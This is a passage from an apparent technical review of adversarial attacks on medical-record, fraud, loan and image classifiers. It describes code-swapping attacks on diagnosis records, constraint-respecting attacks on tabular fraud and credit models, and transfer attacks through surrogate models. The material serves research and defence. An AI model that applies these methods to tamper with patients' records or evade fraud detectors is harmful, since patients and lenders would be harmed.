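Like words, diagnosis codes can't be changed gradually. But the codes within a visit have no order or grammar, so swapping one doesn't disrupt a sentence the way a badly chosen synonym can. Misspelling is less useful than in text, because a mistyped code is either a different diagnosis or an invalid entry that a program can reject by checking the official list.

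Diagnosis codes also have an official hierarchy, unlike words. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (Thukral, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the hierarchy of ICD-10-CM, the US version of the ICD. The code S72.001A belongs to the chapter on injuries and poisoning, the block S70–S79 (injuries to the hip and thigh) and the category S72 (fracture of the femur). The remaining characters give details such as the exact site. An attacker can therefore find related codes by looking in the same category.

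According to Thukral and colleagues, most models ignore this hierarchy and treat every code as a separate symbol. Before training, the codes for a broken right hip and a broken left hip are no more closely related in such a model than those for a broken hip and asthma. The model has to learn which codes are related from patients' records, and many codes are too rare for it to learn much. Two codes with similar meanings can therefore affect a prediction quite differently, as "back pain" and "lumbago" did in the invented clinical note.

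### Choosing which codes to replace

Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, attacked models that predict whether a patient will develop a particular disease. MedAttacker is a black-box attack that uses only the risk score F(V) the model returns for a record V. It first scores each visit by how much the prediction rises when that visit is added to the earlier ones:

ξₜ = F(v₁, …, vₜ) − F(v₁, …, vₜ₋₁)

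It then scores each code cᵢ in the visit by how much the prediction falls when that code alone is removed:

ξₜ,ᵢ = F(V) − F(V without cᵢ)

The second formula is similar to the word ranking that TextFooler uses. TextFooler always starts with the highest-ranked word, but MedAttacker turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to randomly draw a visit, then a code. This lets it try combinations that a fixed ranking would miss.

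For the chosen code, MedAttacker tries up to ten substitutes from the same category and calculates the change each one causes:

Δ(c) = F(V with cᵢ replaced by c) − F(V)

The change produced by the best substitute serves as a reward, and the attack repeats the process until it reaches its limit on codes. Over many rounds, it uses reinforcement learning to raise the probability of choosing positions that led to large rewards. Within a round, each reward counts 5% less than the one before, so the attack favours positions that bring large rewards early.

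If a patient will stay healthy, the attacker wants to raise the risk score, so the best substitute is the code with the largest Δ(c). If the patient will develop the disease, the attacker wants to lower the score, so the best substitute has the most negative Δ(c). The formula in Ye and colleagues covers only the first case. This appears to be a slip in the write-up, since the paper's own example is a patient with the disease whose score falls. The conference version, Ye, Luo and colleagues (2022), has the same formula.

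### An example with invented scores

Suppose a patient will develop heart failure, and the model correctly gives a risk of 0.62, above its threshold of 0.5. The risk is 0.20 with no visits, 0.30 after the first, 0.55 after the second and 0.62 after the third. The visit scores are the increases in risk, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.07, so the attack starts with the second visit about 60% of the time.

That visit has three codes. Removing them one at a time lowers the risk by 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01, so the attack picks the first code 75% of the time once it has chosen the visit. It then tries three substitutes from the same category:

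| Code in that position | Risk | Change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | – | Heart failure |
| Substitute A | 0.58 | −0.04 | Heart failure |
| Substitute B | 0.52 | −0.10 | Heart failure |
| Substitute C | 0.47 | −0.15 | No heart failure |

Substitute C changes the prediction on its own. Under the rule as printed, the attacker would instead choose substitute A, because −0.04 is the largest of the three numbers, and would waste one of the allowed changes.

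Substitute C also lowers the risk below 0.53, the value it would have if the original code were removed. This can happen if the model has learned to associate the new code with healthier patients.

### How often it worked

Ye and colleagues tested MedAttacker on three sets of insurance claims, for heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. A quarter of the patients in each set had the disease. The attack could change at most five codes per patient, in only 20 visits, about half the average number. At four or five codes per visit, those visits contain roughly 85 to 95 codes. With ten substitutes for each code, there are trillions of ways to change five of them.

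The targets were three neural networks designed for health records. RETAIN reads the visits in reverse order and gives some more weight than others. SAnD is a Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, and HiTANet makes particular use of the timing of visits. The success rates were as follows:

| Attack and target | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
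| MedAttacker on HiTANet | 23.1% | 21.9% | 26.8% |
| MedAttacker on RETAIN | 9.0% | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| MedAttacker on SAnD | 3.5% | 12.9% | 4.4% |
| MedAttacker, average | 11.8% | 14.6% | 15.3% |
| PWWS, average | 10.5% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Random swaps, average | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

These rates are lower than under the usual definition, because Ye and colleagues divide by all test patients, including those the model had already got wrong. On heart failure, MedAttacker fooled HiTANet on 426 of 1,848 patients, or 23%. If HiTANet had been right about 80% of them before the attack, the usual success rate would be 29%. The paper doesn't report accuracy on unaltered records, so the actual rate under the usual definition is unknown.

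Choosing the codes carefully made the attack about twelve times as successful as random swaps. But MedAttacker did only slightly better than PWWS, an attack designed for text. Ye and colleagues applied PWWS to health records by treating each visit as a sentence and each code as a word. For kidney disease, MedAttacker fooled the models on an average of 245 patients, compared with 242 for PWWS. MedAttacker's special treatment of visits and dates therefore adds little to a good text attack.

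The choice of substitute code mattered more than the choice of position. MedAttacker's success against HiTANet on heart failure fell from 23.1% to 18.0% when it chose substitutes at random, but only to 22.2% when it started without the visit and code scores. Success rose to 30.5% with 15 changes instead of five, and to 31.3% with five changes spread over up to 40 visits.

Ye and colleagues recommend Transformers as a more robust design because SAnD did well on heart failure and dementia. But SAnD was easier to fool than RETAIN on kidney disease, so the evidence for this advice is weak.

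### Attacks that use the model's parameters

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced an earlier white-box attack, LAVA. It uses the model's internals to choose codes, combining how strongly each entry affects the output with the attention weight the model gives that part of the record. It is also designed to make few changes and to avoid those likely to be detected. The attack reduced the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08. This measure is high when a model finds most of the patients with a disease and raises few false alarms.

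Ye and colleagues compared LAVA with MedAttacker on RETAIN. LAVA was more successful on heart failure (12.3% versus 9.0%) and kidney disease (10.9% versus 8.8%), but less successful on dementia (11.4% versus 14.7%). An attacker with the parameters can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the dementia result means LAVA wasn't the strongest possible white-box attack. Ye and colleagues suggest that the smaller dementia dataset led to inaccurate gradients. Another possible reason is that gradients are a poor guide to replacing whole codes, as they are to replacing words.

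In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed (2021) got much larger effects when they ran LAVA against RETAIN on two other datasets. The attack reduced accuracy from 81% to 43% for predicting deaths in intensive care, and from 73% to 44% for predicting high blood pressure from examinations and clinical tests. They don't state how many entries the attack changed, so changing more entries could explain much of the difference.

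### Is the substitute still true?

Ye and colleagues give one example of a successful attack in full. HiTANet gave a patient with heart failure a risk of 0.70, and three swaps lowered it to 0.33:

| Visit | Original code | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission |
| 5 | 724.2, lumbago | 723.8, a disorder of the neck |
| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, a form of chronic bronchitis |

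They argue that the altered record still looks reasonable because each substitute comes from the same category as the original, but the categories are broad. Lumbago is lower back pain, so a patient who has it may have nothing wrong with their neck. "In remission" means the patient no longer has an active drinking problem, yet the codes for visits 3 and 4 still record alcohol abuse. A relapse could explain this, but the swap has changed the patient's history.

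Some swaps within a category would be harmless. ICD-9 has separate codes for lumbago and unspecified backache (724.5), and a doctor could truthfully use either for many patients. The category alone doesn't distinguish such a swap from one that moves the pain to the neck.

The label here is whether the patient goes on to develop heart failure, and editing an old record doesn't change that. Every edit therefore preserves the label, even replacing the whole record with somebody else's, so requiring label preservation doesn't limit the attacker. Label preservation also doesn't show that the model has made a mistake, because a prediction that is wrong for the patient may still be reasonable given the false record.

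A better test is whether real patients with records like the altered one develop heart failure as often as patients with the original codes. If they do, the model shouldn't have changed its prediction. If they develop it much less often, the lower score is reasonable. The patient may miss out on care because of tampering in either case, but only the first case shows a weakness in the model. More robust training can't correct false codes in the record.

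Ye and colleagues' success rates and example don't distinguish between these cases, and the researchers didn't ask doctors to judge the swaps. Allowing only true substitutes might reduce MedAttacker's success rate as sharply as strict rules about meaning reduced TextFooler's, but nobody appears to have tested this.

### A stricter choice of substitutes

Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) tackle part of this problem in *SurvAttack*. They point out that codes in the same group can exclude each other. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are neighbours in ICD-9 but have different causes, and patients almost never have both. A hip fracture can't be both open and closed. Their attack therefore uses a related code only if it often appears in the records of patients who have the original code. It also uses a separate neural network to compare the whole record before and after each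 change, and stops when the similarity falls below 0.90.

A record that follows these rules is more plausible but can still be false, because two conditions that often occur together don't always do so. SurvAttack most often added the code for a heart attack, which it did in 12.4% of attacks. The models in this study predicted how long patients would go before developing acute kidney injury, and Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research showing that a heart attack makes this injury 2.6 times as likely. A model should therefore predict an earlier injury when someone adds a heart attack to the record.

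The attack almost completely reversed the four models' rankings of patients. The study's main measure was the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. If one patient develops kidney injury after a year and another after three, the model should predict a shorter time for the first. Guessing gives a C-index of 0.5. The models scored between 0.62 and 0.71 before the attack and between 0.06 and 0.08 after it.

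The attack sorted patients by their actual time to injury, which a real attacker wouldn't know in advance, and then pushed each prediction in the direction that would most damage the ranking. The drop in the C-index also depended partly on patients with no recorded injury. When the test included only patients with a known injury date, the C-index of one model, CoxCC, fell from 0.55 to 0.46, while those of two other models still fell to about 0.06.

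### Using attacks to find fragile entries

Attacks can also show which entries in a record deserve a second check. Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, did this with laboratory values and vital signs, which an attacker can change by small amounts. They trained an LSTM to predict deaths in a Boston hospital's intensive care units. Its input was 19 measurements, such as heart rate and blood sodium, for each of 48 hours, or 912 numbers per patient. The model's AUC was 0.91.

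Changing all 912 numbers slightly would reveal little about which ones matter. Sun and colleagues therefore adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack to favour changes to only a few numbers. It looks for the altered record X′ that minimises

g(X′) + λ · Σ|X′ − X|

The first term is essentially the one Carlini and Wagner used. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, weighted by λ. Penalising this sum, rather than the sum of squares, pushes most of the changes to exactly zero.

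Changing 3% of the numbers, about 27 of the 912, was enough to make the model predict death for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive. No change was larger than 0.15 on a scale where 0 is the lowest recorded value of a measurement and 1 the highest. That isn't always small. If heart rates ran from 40 to 140 beats a minute, it would allow a change of up to 15 beats. Turning a prediction of death into one of survival was harder.

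Sun and colleagues then gave every position in the grid a susceptibility score:

score = largest change made there in any patient × share of patients changed there

If the attack changed the sodium level at hour 48 in 20% of patients' records, by at most 0.3, the score would be 0.06. Summed over all 48 hours, the scores were highest for sodium and carbon dioxide when the attack changed the prediction from survival to death, and for creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and sodium when it changed the prediction from death to survival. Body temperature was near the bottom both times. The attack mostly changed measurements from recent hours. SurvAttack, which changed codes, similarly targeted the last visit most.

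Sun and colleagues propose that doctors could use such a ranking to decide which tests to repeat, but the score has weaknesses. One unusual patient can determine the "largest change", and a large change may mean that the model's prediction is hard to change at that point. Sun and colleagues also filled in missing measurements with the patient's average, so some of the fragile entries may be numbers that nobody measured, and repeating a test wouldn't correct those.

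### Few recent tests

Published attacks on diagnosis codes are rare, and SurvAttack, from December 2024, seems to be the most recent. The newer studies closest to this subject mostly test errors that weren't chosen to cause harm. For example, *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care*, a 2025 study of intensive care patients, corrupted 5% to 20% of the coded and numerical data at random. Its model did better than the alternatives at every level of corruption. But random swaps rarely fooled the models in the MedAttacker tests either, so this result is little evidence of how the model would handle deliberately chosen swaps.

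*EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tests language models that answer questions about patients by querying their records. Average success fell from 62.2% on clean questions to 37.9% on "noise" questions. Some of these refer to an event that isn't in the record, and the model should report that it found nothing. This is a serious weakness, but it differs from a prediction changing after a code swap.

A natural next test would be to attack models that use the ICD hierarchy. Thukral and colleagues added information about each code's wider groups to two types of model, and predictions improved significantly in 26 of 28 comparisons. In such models, codes in the same group share part of their description, so swapping one for another might change the prediction less, but Thukral and colleagues didn't attack their models. A model that treats related codes as interchangeable could also miss real differences, such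 as whether an alcohol problem is active or in remission.

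## How do attacks work on tables whose columns constrain one another?

Swapping diagnosis codes can make a patient's record false, but altering a row in a table of loans, payments or laboratory results can also make the row impossible. A simple check can then reject the row before the classifier labels it. Pixel noise rarely has this problem, because each pixel can take any brightness between black and white, regardless of its neighbours.

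*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers and describes the rules a row has to satisfy. The attacker cannot change some columns, such as blood group or date of birth. Each column has its own type and range, and some columns depend on others, as when total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt.

Categories need special care because classifiers work with numbers. Developers usually convert a card type with one-hot encoding, which uses one column per type and puts a 1 in the column for the right type and a 0 in the others. If Visa is (1, 0) and Mastercard is (0, 1), noise of 0.1 can change a Visa card to (0.9, 0.1), which doesn't represent any card type.

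### A loan that can't exist

The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of 10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of 10,000 × 0.01 / (1 − 1.01⁻³⁶), or 332.14. If an attacker raises the amount by 1%, to 10,100, and leaves the other columns unchanged, the record becomes impossible, because the correct instalment is now 335.46.

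Ordinary PGD almost always produces impossible loans. It moves each column in whichever direction increases the error, so it may raise the amount while lowering the instalment. Even if it raises both, the instalment would equal 335.46 only by coincidence, because the formula allows just one instalment for a given amount, rate and term, whereas a range would allow many.

### Attacks that obey the rules

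Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, describe how Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent (CAPGD), which some of them had helped develop earlier, adapts PGD to tables. It subtracts a penalty for every broken rule from the score that the attack tries to raise:

error score − sum of penalties

For example, if a borrower's open accounts can't exceed their total accounts, the penalty can be the size of the excess. A row with 12 open accounts but only 10 total accounts then has a penalty of 2, and a valid row has a penalty of 0.

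CAPGD also repairs the row after every step. If a step raises the loan to 10,100 and lowers the instalment to 330, the program overwrites the instalment with 335.46, so the next step starts from a loan that could exist. The attacker can no longer choose the instalment freely, but can still change the amount, rate and term.

MOEVA is a slower attack that uses an evolutionary search instead of gradients. It keeps a pool of altered rows and favours those that lower the probability of the correct class, stay close to the original and break few rules. The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, because it is fast, and then MOEVA.

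The second stage can make the attack much more effective. Djilani and colleagues tested the model TabICL on web addresses, some of them from phishing sites that imitate real ones to steal passwords. It correctly identified 96.7% of one class before the attack, 82.9% after CAPGD and 20.2% after CAA.

### Learning the rules from the data

These attacks need somebody to write down the rules. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a program to find combinations of values that almost never occur in the training data. It might find, for example, that clients a bank has never contacted before always have "unknown" as the outcome of the previous campaign. Each rule may have exceptions in up to 1% of cases, so a few faulty rows don't hide a real pattern.

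CaFA then attacks in two stages. The first is a version of PGD that scales each step to the column's range, rounds whole numbers and keeps exactly one category per group. It can also repeat the attack, freezing the least useful column each time, so that fewer columns change. In the second stage, a logic solver looks for values that satisfy the learned rules while changing as few additional columns as possible.

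The number of rules involves a trade-off. With too few, the attacker can produce impossible rows without breaking any, while too many will exclude real rows. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured this on bank marketing data by deliberately breaking rules that they knew to be true:

| Set of learned rules | Real rows accepted | Broken rows caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100 rules | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 rules | 88.3% | 75.1% |
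| 3.5 million rules | 14.4% | 100% |
| 51,000 rules from an older method | 99.1% | 7.9% |

They chose the set of 5,000. It still misses a quarter of the broken rows, so a row that passes isn't necessarily possible.

The learned rules didn't help in a practical test on 11 real phishing pages, because they missed subtle relations between different kinds of link. Ben-Tov and colleagues edited each page's code and address by hand, using the altered rows as instructions. Six of the 11 pages then evaded the detector. The version of the attack that only limited the number of changed columns did just as well.

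Much of the protection that earlier researchers thought rules between columns gave a classifier came from using weak attacks. On phishing data, their attacks succeeded at most 60% of the time under learned rules, while CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time under rules learned by the same method.

### Decision trees and queries

Many fraud and credit models use decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to a row. A tree might test whether the loan is above 12,000 and then whether the borrower's income is below 40,000. Raising the loan from 10,000 to 10,100 changes neither result, so the tree's output stays the same. The output jumps when the loan passes 12,000. The tree's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. The same is true of models built with XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the outputs of many trees, so CAPGD cannot use the gradient to choose its changes.

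Attackers can query the model instead. MOEVA and Square Attack need only the model's probabilities. HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's final answer, starts from an altered row that the model gets wrong and moves it closer to the original while keeping the answer wrong.

Djilani and colleagues ran CAA on three datasets, using MOEVA for the tree models. The loan data come from Lending Club, an American lender, and the medical data record whether patients in intensive care survived. The medical table has 186 columns and 31 rules. Each cell gives the share of positive rows that the model classified correctly before and after the attack:

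| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (trees) | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest (trees) | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| RLN (neural network) | 68.1% → 0.0% | 94.4% → 10.6% | 77.5% → 60.9% |
| TabPFNv2 (foundation model) | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
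| TabICL (foundation model) | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |

Trees aren't safe just because they lack a gradient. The direct search also missed some damaging rows. On the loan data, it reduced the random forest's accuracy to 27.5%, but rows altered to fool VIME, a neural network, reduced the forest's accuracy to 6.5%. An attacker can get around the missing gradient by attacking a neural network and relying on the altered rows to transfer to the trees.

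How the attacker applies the rules also matters. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a tree model that detects network intrusions. With no rules, HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the model's answers, but it put numbers as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold only 0 or 1. Repairing the rows after the attack reduced this to 42.9% of answers. A2PM, an attack better suited to tables, changed 89.2% while keeping the categories valid, and took 0.17 seconds instead of more than three minutes.

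Silva and colleagues' program, AURORA, discounts unrealistic rows and gives the model a robustness score out of 100. In the worst case, the score was 73 with unrestricted attacks and 13 with suitable ones. A test full of impossible rows can therefore make a fragile model look robust. However, they checked only individual columns and left rules between columns to future work.

### Tabular foundation models

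Unlike the other models in the table, TabPFNv2 and TabICL come pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. They classify a new row by processing it together with up to 10,000 labelled rows, without further training. Djilani and colleagues found them about as fragile as XGBoost and much more fragile than STG.

Tabular foundation models such as TabICL could also help an attacker, who can use one as a substitute for the target model instead of training their own. In the intensive care data, rows altered to fool TabICL reduced XGBoost's score from 80.4% to 56.7%.

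Replacing some of the labelled rows with adversarial versions raised a foundation model's score on the loan data from 9.9% to 41.2%. STG scored 81.5% after adversarial training, which is somewhat suspicious because the ordinary STG scored only 66.0% on unaltered rows. The measure counts only positive rows, so a model can raise its score by giving the positive answer more often, and one that always gave it would score 100%.

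### FraudBench: when the attacker applies the rules

Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested how the results change when the same attack follows different rules. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD (card fraud) | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the columns are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS (online payment fraud) | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts |
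| LCLD (Lending Club loan defaults) | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Instalment formula, inequalities, valid loan term |
| Sparkov (simulated card fraud) | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories, ranges |

The experiments used a random tenth of each dataset, and every main experiment was repeated with three random seeds. The three model families were a small neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the probabilities from logistic regression, XGBoost and the neural network. CAPGD took ten steps with a budget of 0.1, or a tenth of the standard deviation for a numerical column.

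The attacks followed three protocols. The first ignored the constraints between columns. The second ran the same attack and then removed the records that violated the constraints. The third repaired each record after every step of the attack so that it met the constraints. This protocol had two versions, one of which also froze the columns that an attacker couldn't control. For example, a borrower can misstate their income but can't edit a credit bureau's files.

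The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), because accuracy is misleading when fraud is so rare. The neural network's results were as follows, with "valid successes" meaning changed answers on records that obey all the rules:

| | IEEE-CIS | LCLD | Sparkov |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-AUC, unaltered | 0.433 | 0.308 | 0.626 |
| PR-AUC, no rules | 0.075 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| PR-AUC, repair at each step | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.440 |
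| PR-AUC, repair and frozen columns | 0.412 | 0.105 | 0.501 |
| Valid successes, filtering afterwards | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Valid successes, repair at each step | 93.7 | 2,071.0 | 17.0 |
| Valid successes, repair and frozen columns | 4.3 | 2,832.3 | 13.0 |

On the loan data, filtering left only 3.7 valid successes on average, because the unrestricted attack did not keep the instalment consistent with the rest of the loan and nearly all its successes broke the formula. Filtering counts the successes that happened to be valid, not the valid ones an attacker could have found, so it made the model look almost perfectly safe when it was not. With the same budget, the attack restricted to valid records found 2,832.3. It also lowered the PR-AUC as much as the unrestricted attack did, to near the score of about 0.11 that a completely reversed ranking of these loans would get. A random ranking would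 score about 0.20, so the model was ranking the loans almost exactly backwards.

Freezing columns increased the number of valid successes on the loan data. With repair alone, 73.2% of the changed answers came from valid records, which implies about 2,830 changed answers in total. That is almost the same as the number with frozen columns, so freezing the columns barely reduced how many answers the attacker could change. The repair step enforces the instalment formula but not every other rule, and the invalid records probably broke rules such as the limit on open accounts, which an attacker can't break when the account columns are frozen.

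Freezing columns had the opposite effect on IEEE-CIS because the model relies mostly on columns that a payer can't control, such as internal risk features. By the same calculation, about 198 answers changed with repair alone and 4.3 changed after freezing. Whether an attacker's limits protect a model therefore depends on how much the model relies on columns the attacker can change.

The CAPGD baseline in this comparison is weaker than standard CAPGD. CAPGD differs from PGD in its penalties and repairs, but the first two protocols enforce no rules during the attack, so Zeng and colleagues seem to have switched these off. The 3.7 result therefore doesn't show how CAPGD normally performs. TabularBench, a 2024 benchmark that covers many more neural networks, already used attacks with built-in rules. FraudBench adds tree models and rare fraud cases, and directly measures how misleading filtering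 can be.

The rules in FraudBench may also restrict the attacker too much. With a budget of 0.1, the attack can lower a category's 1 only to 0.9 and raise a 0 only to 0.1. The repair step keeps the largest value, so it always restores the original category. Unless Zeng and colleagues also rescaled these columns, the attack could never change a category. Real fraudsters can choose a different type of purchase, so the low counts on Sparkov may understate the danger.

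The counts for the loan data, however, may overstate how useful the attack is to a borrower. They include every changed prediction, but a borrower gains nothing by changing a prediction of repayment to one of default. Zeng and colleagues also report no success rates, so it isn't clear what share of the attacked loans the count of 2,832.3 represents.

### Which model and which defence?

The choice of protocol also changed which model looked best. Under Square Attack with no rules, the neural network had the highest PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS (0.109) and XGBoost the lowest (0.037). After filtering, XGBoost had the highest (0.548) and the neural network the lowest (0.432). On the loan data, XGBoost ranked first without the rules and the ensemble ranked first after filtering.

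The filtered ranking is probably a poor measure of robustness. No records from the gradient attack on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov survived filtering, yet the filtered PR-AUC was identical to that for unaltered data. The program apparently restored the original records, in which case the filtered ranking mostly shows which model performs best without an attack. Zeng and colleagues didn't run Square Attack with built-in rules, so FraudBench doesn't show whether trees are more robust against a realistic attacker.

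Square Attack may also be too weak a test for tree-based models. On CCFD, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but fell to 0.002 under HopSkipJump. But HopSkipJump may have made larger changes. Based on the stated split, the CCFD test set also has only about ten fraud cases, so all results on it are unstable.

Zeng and colleagues tested three defences. They used the strictest protocol, with repair and frozen columns, except on CCFD, which has no rules. The PR-AUC under attack was:

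| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Z-score check | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| LCLD | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on all three datasets with rules, and on the loan data it restored PR-AUC to its level on unaltered records. The ensemble did very badly on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, so combining different models does not guarantee robustness.

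The z-score check measures how many standard deviations a value lies from its column's average and pulls anything beyond three back to three. This hardly restricts an attack that moves each value by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, since a value of 1.0 can become 1.1 without being corrected. The check also alters genuine extreme values, which may be signs of fraud. That could explain why it made the results worse on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov.

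### What "imperceptible" can mean for a row

Anyone comparing two versions of a row can see every changed number, but often nobody looks at either one. Zeng and colleagues point out that checking every card payment by hand would cost too much. Researchers have therefore proposed other ways to judge whether a change to a table is inconspicuous.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tests five attacks, originally developed for images, on four models and eleven datasets. Besides success rates, it measures how far the row moved (proximity) and how many columns changed (sparsity). A third measure, sensitivity, divides each change by the column's standard deviation, so a change of 1 counts as 2 in a column with a standard deviation of 0.5 and as 0.1 in one with a standard deviation of 10.

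Their fourth measure, deviation, accounts for how columns normally vary together. Suppose loan amounts and instalments have a correlation of 0.95, and both have a standard deviation of 1 after rescaling. Raising both by 1 moves a row an ordinary distance of 1.41, and so does raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. The deviation is about 1.0 in the first case and 6.3 in the second, because large loans rarely have small instalments. With two columns, a common threshold for calling a row an outlier is a deviation of about 2.4.

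A row with a low deviation can still be impossible. The loan of 10,100 with an instalment of 332.14 is so close to an ordinary loan that it would hardly stand out statistically, but any program that recalculates the instalment would reject it. A row can also obey every formal rule and still look suspicious, for example if the applicant reports a high income and no job. Dyrmishi and colleagues call this a lack of plausibility. They found that 23 of the 53 papers focused on whether altered rows were feasible, but only one explicitly examined whether they were plausible.

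A small change to a table can alter the correct answer, as it can with words and diagnosis codes. Changing "employed" to "unemployed" affects only one column, but Dyrmishi and colleagues note that a lender might then be right to reject the application.

Small changes can still save the attacker work, even if nobody looks at the data. In the phishing experiment, changing a few characters of a web address took little work, whereas a different address might have required buying a new domain. The effort depends on the column. Adding 1% to a stated income is easy, but changing a laboratory result by 1% may require access to the hospital's computer system. Even a tiny change could expose the attacker if somebody later compares the row with a payslip or the original laboratory report.

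## Why do such small changes work?

Adversarial examples fill large regions of the input space. Szegedy and colleagues first suspected that they lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling would almost never hit, but Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 progressively further in the direction given by the signs of its gradient and found that the network's answers stayed wrong over a wide range of distances. An attacker therefore needs only roughly the right direction and a big enough step. This does not explain why such a direction exists near almost every input.

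### Many tiny effects

In the linear worked example, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score because there are 150,528 values. Goodfellow and colleagues give the same explanation for deep networks. Deep networks aren't linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this near-linearity also makes the networks easy to attack.

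"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" cites the success of its one-step attack, which treats a network as if it were linear, as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. The paper also reports tests on an RBF network, a much less linear classifier that responds strongly only to inputs close to a pattern it has learned. The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

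According to Serban and colleagues, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin objected that the ordinary signal also grows with the number of pixels. Suppose malignant and benign moles differ by 0.1 at every pixel, always in the direction of the weight. With weights of 0.001, this difference changes the score by about 15 points, while noise of 0.02 changes it by 3. The ratio is five to one however many pixels there are. Small noise can therefore outweigh the signal only if the classifier relies on differences between the classes that are themselves small at each pixel, and the linear explanation doesn't show why it would.

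*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the assumption of linearity. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did. This rules out the strict version of the linear explanation, under which both images would lie in the same region. A looser version could still be true, because the slope may change only slightly from one region to the next.

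### Patterns that mean nothing to people

A classifier has a good reason to rely on faint differences if they predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make this idea precise. A feature is any number f(x) that one can compute from an image, such as how furry the animal looks, rescaled to have an average of 0. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

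average of y · f(x) > 0

and robust if it is still useful after an attacker has added the worst allowed noise r to each image:

average of [ lowest value of y · f(x + r) ] > 0

A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats could be useful for classification but not robust, because a little noise can remove it or add it to a photograph of a dog. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using such textures.

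To test whether these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network normally on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a class at random and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network predict that class. They then relabelled the image to match. A photograph of a dog might get faint noise and the label "cat", which would look like a mistake to a person. They limited each change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, equivalent to changing every value by about 2.3 brightness levels.

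Finally, they trained a new network on the altered images alone and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. In a second version, they replaced the random labels with a fixed shift, so that every image of one class got the label of the next. They ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
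| Altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The new network had never seen a correctly labelled cat, except by chance, so it must have learned to recognise cats from patterns in the noise that also appear in real photographs of cats.

One weakness of the random version is that the noise may also add a trace of the new class's visible features. Ilyas and colleagues cite a replication by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. The shifted version addresses this weakness because its visible content consistently points to the wrong class, so a network that learned from that content would do worse than guessing.

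In the reverse experiment, they built training images that contained mainly the features used by a hardened network. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with 85.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 48.2% under attack with a budget of 0.25. Ordinary training on the original images gave 95.3% and 4.5%. Fragility therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method.

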